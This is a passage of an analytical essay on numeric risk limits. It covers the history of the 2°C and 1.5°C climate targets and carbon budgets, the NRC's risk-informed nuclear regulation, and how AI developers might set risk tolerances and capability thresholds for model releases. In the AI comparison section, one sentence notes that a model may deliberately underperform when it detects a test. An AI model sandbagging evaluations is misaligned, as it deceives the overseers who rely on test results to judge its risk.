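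American diplomats resisted the 2°C limit for years and reportedly had it removed from a draft summit statement in 2008. At Cancún in 2010, governments committed to holding warming below 2°C. Small island states, some of which could disappear under rising seas, wanted a limit of 1.5°C and secured a review of the question. The review's experts concluded in 2015 that treating warming of up to 2°C as safe was inadequate. In the Paris Agreement later that year, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

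Scientists informed these decisions but did not supply the number. Shortly before the Paris conference, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues pointed out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. Researchers could show that harm rises steeply with warming. Very hot days, for example, become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C. But Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of a single temperature at which the whole planet goes from safe to dangerous. Anyone choosing a limit therefore has to weigh the damage against the cost of cutting emissions, and decide whether a limit based on an average is acceptable if half the world will "live dangerously".

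The temperature target has been compared to a single speed limit for all roads. Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who studied the target's history and support it, wrote that it had "emerged nearly by chance". NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* quotes them as saying that policymakers had treated it as a scientific result, while scientists had treated it as a political issue.

### From a temperature to a carbon budget

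A power company can't work out from a temperature limit how much coal it may burn. Scientists partly solve this problem with carbon budgets. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since the industrial revolution, so any ceiling on temperature implies a maximum total. Leaving other greenhouse gases aside,

remaining budget = remaining warming ÷ warming per tonne of carbon dioxide.

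Five more years of emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If the world had 0.1°C left before reaching its temperature limit, it could therefore emit about 200 billion tonnes. If each tonne turned out to cause a third more warming, it could emit only 150 billion.

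Because nobody knows the exact warming per tonne, scientists attach a probability to each budget. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a 67% chance. The difference is about two and a half years of emissions. Even if governments chose the smaller budget, using all of it would mean accepting a one-in-three chance of missing the target.

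Engineers would never accept a 67% chance of avoiding a plane crash. The same odds are easier to accept for staying below 1.5°C because warming of 1.51°C is only slightly worse than 1.49°C. If exceeding 1.5°C meant extinction, hardly anyone would accept a 67% chance of staying below it.

In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C without agreeing how sure they wanted to be of doing so, although the probability they choose changes how much they can emit. CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, notes that the agreement also leaves "well below" undefined, which is convenient for politicians who may not keep their promises.

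Budgets also change when scientists revise their estimates, even if the temperature ceiling stays the same. Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at about 130 billion tonnes, or roughly three years of emissions. That is 370 billion tonnes less than the climate panel's figure for 2020. Six years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year account for 240 billion of the difference, so most of the rest must come from revised estimates.

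### The dispute over the two-degree target

*Ditch the 2C warming goal* (2014), by the political scientist David Victor and the former NASA official Charles Kennel, is the best-known attack on the 2°C target. It called the target politically and scientifically wrong-headed. Victor and Kennel thought the target unachievable without "heroic assumptions" about global cooperation and unproven technology, as Dickinson College's *Ditch the 2°C limit?* summarises their case. They also objected that governments could not use it to work out a definite quantity of emissions to cut. Kennel said diplomats who negotiate over a temperature "do not know what they are signing up to". In a passage that edie quotes, they said the goal meanwhile let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action". They wanted governments to track several "vital signs" of the planet's health instead.

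The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, replied that these arguments "don't hold water". Knutti and colleagues gave a fuller defence of temperature as the quantity to limit. They wanted a quantity that is clearly related to the goal, that people can observe accurately both now and in the past, that people know how to control, and that is easy to explain. Global temperature largely meets these conditions. The alternatives they considered do worse in one way or another:

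- **Greenhouse gas concentrations** are easy to observe, but the damage doesn't follow them closely, and temperatures would keep changing for decades after concentrations stopped rising.
- **The heat absorbed by the whole planet** is attractive to physicists, but the record is short and most of the heat goes into the oceans, so it is a poor guide to effects on land.
- **Sea level** responds so slowly that it would go on rising for thousands of years even if temperatures were steady.

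Combining several measures, as Victor and Kennel proposed, would start a new argument about which to include and how to weigh them.

Knutti and colleagues partly agreed with the critics about the politics. They thought the target had been useful for anchoring discussions but had failed to bring about the necessary emissions cuts. Carbon budgets don't fully resolve Victor and Kennel's objection, because they set a global total without dividing it among countries. Each government writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, so it can endorse 1.5°C and still pledge cuts that are far too small.

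Defenders of the target reply that a common ceiling at least makes the pledges comparable. Every year UNEP adds them up, works out how much warming they would lead to and publishes the shortfall. According to UNEP, experts in 2015 expected countries' pledges to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming. The October 2026 figure was 2.6°C. The target can't account for all of this improvement, because solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. The improvement has also stopped. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that governments' collective action has essentially stalled for five years.

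### The record so far

In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for a full calendar year for the first time. The limit refers to averages over decades, so this didn't count as breaking it. Long-term warming is now roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). But in September 2026 UNEP became the first UN agency to state unambiguously that the world would miss the target, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. A month later, in its yearly emissions gap report, UNEP called exceeding 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable".

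The best course UNEP could still find has warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. Even then, the chance of getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 is only about 50%. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) sets out how far governments are from that course:

| Change in yearly emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed for the lowest overshoot | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts if governments keep all their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

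Getting back to 1.5°C would also mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is unsure whether anyone can do this.

UNEP had to change the scenario it uses to measure the emissions gap in the same report. It put the gap for 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, measured from the new best course. Measured from the previous year's scenario, the gap would have been 25 billion, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP had good reason to replace the old scenario, which assumed cuts from 2020 that never happened, but a reader who saw only the smaller number might think governments had made progress. The gap between what countries promise and what their policies would achieve also appeared to narrow, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement. UNEP disclosed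 both changes, so readers can correct for them.

Governments have kept the same temperature target, but meeting it now means bringing temperatures back down after exceeding it. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, says the goal "must now be approached from above", Argus Media reports. Knutti and colleagues had noted in 2015 that nobody had settled whether the target was a limit never to exceed or a level to reach eventually.

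Lawyers can use the number too. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that the parties to the Paris Agreement had agreed on. It also held that countries' pledges must be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal. The opinion isn't binding, but it gives people who challenge a weak climate plan a standard that the word "dangerous" in the 1992 convention couldn't provide.

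### Where the comparison with AI holds

Governments' failure to stay below 1.5°C is weak evidence about whether an AI developer should adopt a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. The climate target limits temperature, a cause of harm that people have measured for more than a century, so they could see warming approach the limit. The AI limit would apply to the probability of the harm itself, which nobody can observe. A developer might get no sign that this probability was too high until a catastrophe happened.

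A closer counterpart would be a ceiling on something developers can test, such as the length of hacking tasks a model can complete. Such a ceiling meets some of Knutti and colleagues' conditions. It is easy to explain, and a company controls its own model more directly than any government controls the climate. But the record covers only a few years, and a model may underperform deliberately if it detects a test.

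The comparison with climate targets is weakest on the link to harm. Scientists agree that more warming causes more damage, though the details are complex. It is far less settled how much harm a more capable hacking model would add, as SaferAI's cyberattack study showed. The computing power used in training, which Scher and colleagues propose capping, is easier to measure, but it is also only a rough guide to danger.

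For the same reason, AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget. Scientists can calculate a carbon budget because they know roughly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but a developer can't calculate the highest test score that would give a 67% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The developer could still state how sure it must be that a model's risk is below the ceiling, for example by promising to hold the model back unless it is 95% confident. The Paris Agreement didn't specify how sure countries must be of staying below its temperature ceiling.

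Victor and Kennel's complaint would also apply to a limit on the total risk from all AI companies if nobody divided it among them. Each company could support the limit and assume that the others would reduce their risk. A ceiling on the capability of each model avoids this problem because a company can tell whether its own model exceeds it.

AI developers would have much less time to respond than governments had. Thirty years passed between the EU ministers' declaration and UNEP's admission that the world would miss the 1.5°C target. If a ceiling were set at four times the length of hacking task that models can complete today, models would reach it in under ten months at the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. A company that found its model had exceeded the ceiling could withdraw it, but by then someone might have stolen a copy or used it in an attack.

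## Can numbers inform decisions without deciding them?

A developer can test whether a model has passed a capability ceiling, but it needs some idea of the risk to decide where the ceiling should be. One proposal is to use a numeric risk tolerance as one input when setting ceilings, and again when deciding whether to release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly had useful estimates of accident risk but did not trust them enough to base decisions on them alone.

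### Risk-based and risk-informed decisions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote most of its rules without estimating probabilities. Its engineers assumed a set of accidents and required every plant to have systems that could cope with them. They added safety margins and several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that safety would never depend on a single component. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) acknowledged that these rules contained unstated judgements about probability. For example, regulators left a rupture of the reactor vessel out of the assumed accidents because they considered it too improbable.

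The commissioners wanted their staff to use risk assessment more widely to complement the older rules, as far as the methods and data allowed. One commenter on the draft policy thought it was biased towards deregulation, while another feared it would add a layer of rules. A third complained that it gave no consistent criteria for accepting a risk estimate as part of the case for a licensing decision.

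In March 1999 the NRC's commissioners approved the final text of a staff white paper defining "risk-based" and "risk-informed" decisions. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999), which contains the approved text, defines a risk-based decision as one "solely based on the numerical results of a risk assessment". In a risk-informed decision, regulators consider those results together with other factors, such as defence in depth, safety margins and engineering judgement.

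The commissioners declined to endorse risk-based decisions because the estimates were too uncertain, particularly about whether they covered all possible accidents. An estimate includes only the accidents that analysts have thought of and know how to model, and nobody can calculate how much risk the others add. The same problem affects AI, where researchers have no accepted way to model loss of control.

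The commissioners placed risk-informed decisions on a spectrum between ignoring the number and relying on it completely. A decision can therefore be called risk-informed whether the number counted a little or a lot.

### How a nuclear plant gets approval for a change

Suppose the operator of a nuclear plant wants to test some of its valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out five principles for such a change:

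1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects.

The numeric guidelines belong to the fourth principle. One set concerns the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor's core:

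| Calculated increase per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers the change, normally without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

If testing the valves less often adds 5 in a million to a plant's existing 50 in a million, the total is 55 in a million and the application can go forward. At a plant already at 98 in a million, the same change would bring the total to 103 in a million, over the guideline of 100. A second set of guidelines, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

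The NRC describes the lines between these categories as "intentionally blurry", because it wants to keep some discretion and the calculations are only approximate. The closer a calculated result is to a line, the more intensively NRC staff examine the application. An operator whose result slightly exceeds a guideline has to explain what contributes most to the risk, how realistic the estimate is, how much risk earlier changes have added, and whether it could get the same benefit with less risk. The operator may argue that the calculation leaves out some safety benefit or exaggerates part of the danger.

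A low risk estimate isn't enough to justify a change that fails the other principles. If the operator wanted to remove a backup system and calculated that this would add only 1 in 10 million to the risk, the NRC could still refuse because too much would then depend on the remaining system. An AI regulator could similarly reject a model with a low risk estimate if a single filter were all that stopped people from using it to make a weapon.

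### Apostolakis's defence

George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who also sat on the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee, defended this use of risk assessment in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He argued that it complements traditional safety methods and that critics should judge it in that role. The uncertainties exist whether or not anyone tries to quantify them.

An earlier version of the paper, Apostolakis (2003), describes a risk assessment of the power units on the space shuttle. Engineers using a traditional method had identified 313 ways the units could fail and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. In the risk assessment, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle or its crew, and two of those scenarios were missing from the list. Engineers could therefore direct their efforts better even if the total probability was wrong,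 as long as the relative sizes of the risks were roughly right.

Apostolakis qualified his defence. He thought nobody should use a risk assessment in a decision until independent experts had reviewed it. He also listed what the assessments of the time handled badly or not at all, including human errors during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and design errors. He praised analysts for not rushing to assign failure rates to software on dubious assumptions, and wanted engineers to guard against software failures by traditional means, such as extensive testing.

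Most of the items on that list matter for AI, and an AI regulator has fewer established rules to rely on. When the NRC began to use risk estimates, it already had a large body of engineering rules, and Apostolakis stressed that these remained largely intact. AI developers mostly have capability thresholds and safeguards that they chose themselves a few years ago. Using a doubtful risk estimate is therefore less safe in AI, because the other evidence it would be weighed against is also doubtful.

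In Apostolakis's account, people in an industry first doubt risk assessment, then use it to find dangers they had missed, and only later trust it enough to relax requirements. American nuclear regulators reached the last stage about 25 years after the first full study in 1975. AI developers could follow the same order, using risk estimates to justify extra safeguards for some years before using them to justify fewer.

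### Tolerances behind capability thresholds

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a risk-informed approach for AI that would use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Regulators would use the computing power spent on training a model only to identify models that need a closer look. Capability thresholds would trigger safeguards and be the basis for most decisions. A risk tolerance would mainly help a developer decide where to set the capability thresholds.

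To do this, the developer would first set its risk tolerance, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds had mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to do so. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example when few attackers could get access to the model.

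A company would not have to follow the tolerance. It could find that one of its capability thresholds allowed more risk than the tolerance and still keep the threshold, because the capability was very beneficial or the company had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues also suggested directly comparing the risk estimate with the tolerance before a release, in case the capability thresholds had missed something or become outdated. They wanted companies to give the tolerance more weight if estimates became more reliable.

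Koessler and colleagues would have companies state a number that need not bind them. Later proposals have given the number both more and less force. Under the framework of Campos and colleagues, a developer must suspend development if it cannot reach the level of protection its tolerance requires. The EU's Code of Practice binds companies to a criterion, but that criterion need not include a number.

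The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a survey of expert views on thresholds in 2025. Researchers had invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. The experts generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as deciding whether to scrutinize a model further, add safeguards, pause its development or release it. They also widely agreed that nobody should use computing power alone to decide that a model's risk is unacceptable.

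These answers fit the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues proposed, but they are not independent support for it, because Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers and the survey took some of its definitions from the earlier one. The survey also did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and the survey paper acknowledges that this may have implied they were desirable. Some participants questioned their suitability anyway.

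Most participants wanted companies to disclose publicly when they had exceeded a threshold, but disagreed on what else the companies should do. They also thought governments should be able to enforce thresholds, which would be difficult if a threshold were only one consideration among many.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack carried out with its model's help, and its experts put the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Under a risk-based rule, the developer has to choose a single figure from that range to compare with the limit.

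The middle of the range could mean several things. Halfway between the two ends on an ordinary scale is about 1 in 200. For a range this wide, it is more natural to count in multiples, which puts the middle at about 1 in 3,200, since that is about 32 times the low end and a thirty-second of the high end. The developer could also take an average. If the experts consider each tenfold step in the range equally likely, the average for a range from a to b is

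(b − a) / ln(b/a) = (0.01 − 0.00001) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.00145,

or about 1 in 690.

| Figure used | Risk per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1 in 100,000 | A tenth of it |
| Middle, counting in multiples | 1 in 3,200 | About 3 times |
| Average | 1 in 690 | About 14 times |
| High end | 1 in 100 | 100 times |

The developer may release the model only if it uses the low end, which is the hardest choice to defend. With a looser limit of 1 in 1,000, it could release the model if it used the 1 in 3,200 figure, but not if it used the average. To keep to its limit honestly, a company would therefore have to specify in advance which figure it would use.

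The average is the best candidate for that figure, because it is the developer's overall probability of a catastrophe in the coming year after accounting for its own uncertainty. The NRC also starts by comparing averages with its guidelines. It then expects operators to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not change the result, since an average covers only the uncertainties that analysts included in their model.

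Comparing the high end of the estimated range with the limit protects people better, but it blocks more models that are safe enough. In this example, the true risk has a one-in-three chance of being within the limit of 1 in 10,000, because one of the range's three tenfold steps lies below it.

A risk-informed process could make the developer investigate before anyone decides. Koessler and colleagues suggest several things that exceeding a tolerance might trigger, and a developer could combine them as follows:

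- **Board notice:** The safety team gives the directors the whole range, explains which assumptions produce the high end, and reports what earlier releases have already added to the risk.
- **Outside review:** Independent experts check those assumptions and look for kinds of attack that the estimate leaves out.
- **Further tests:** The developer and outside evaluators test whatever contributes most to the uncertainty, such as how often attackers get around the safeguards.
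- **A regulator's consent:** If the average is still above the limit, the developer needs permission to go ahead, and the regulator can refuse.

Suppose the high end depends on the assumption that skilled attackers usually defeat the safeguards. If tests show that they rarely do, and the high end falls to about 1 in 2,700, the average falls to the limit of 1 in 10,000. The directors could then approve the release if they were satisfied with the other evidence. If attackers usually succeed in the tests, the developer has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. It could also release the model to a small group of vetted customers first, much as the NRC expects operators to introduce a change more slowly when its effects are uncertain.

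If the tests are inconclusive, the process doesn't make the model any safer. Directors who approve it anyway are accepting an average risk 14 times their stated tolerance. They might have a good reason, such as a benefit they did not anticipate when they set the tolerance, but they can no longer say that 1 in 10,000 is the most risk they accept.

### When a limit can be overridden

A developer with billions of dollars depending on a release will usually be able to find a reason to exceed its limit. Koessler and colleagues expect release decisions to depend partly on whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Companies are under the most pressure to release in that situation, so a limit that can be exceeded for that reason may never prevent a release.

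Apostolakis himself saw risk assessment lose influence in this way, which he called "an unexpected consequence of good intentions" in a conference talk, *My Favorite Complaints* (2003). He complained that once risk assessment was only one input to a decision, its rigour suffered, decisions became more subjective and the assessment counted for less. He had also acknowledged that no formal method existed for combining risk estimates with traditional safety methods, so the result depended on the decision-maker's judgement.

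The NRC's wording also became less strict. A draft of the fourth principle quoted by the NRC (1997) required that increases in risk "do not cause the NRC Safety Goals to be exceeded". Under the 2018 guide, increases need only be consistent with the intent of the safety goals policy. But the main figure for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, stayed the same.

The NRC's limits keep some force because an operator that wants an exception has to justify it to the regulator, which can refuse. Some operators may approve certain changes themselves, but only if their results stay within the guidelines. Otherwise, they have to submit the change for review. An AI developer that wrote its own tolerance and decided when to exceed it would be copying the NRC's flexibility without the regulator's review.

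One remedy is to let the developer use its discretion only to be more cautious than the limit requires. It could hold back a model that met the limit, for example because its safeguards all relied on the same filter, but it would need an outsider's consent to release a model that exceeded the limit. If no regulator has the power to give or refuse that consent, the developer could grant the power to an independent body whose members it could not replace for refusing.

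A developer could also promise to publish its risk estimate and its reasons each time it exceeded its limit. This would not stop a release, but outsiders could count the exceptions and check whether the developer gave the same excuse every time. If it exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000 for eight of its ten latest models, they would know that the limit was not its real tolerance. The developer's lawyers would worry about how the published reasons would look to a jury. This might make directors more reluctant to approve exceptions, but it might also persuade the developer not to make the promise.

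A stronger design adds a hard limit well above the working one. Suppose nobody may approve a model whose average risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, whatever its benefits. The model in the example, at 1 in 690, could not be approved. If further tests lowered the top of its range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, its average risk would fall to about 1 in 1,250. The developer could then ask for an exception to the working limit, with published reasons and outside consent.

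The hard limit is itself a risk-based rule, so it gives the developer a reason to understate the risk. The developer in the example could get under it by lowering its average by about a third, which reviewers might not notice. But it would still have to justify exceeding the working limit unless it lowered its estimate by a factor of 14, which would be much harder to hide.
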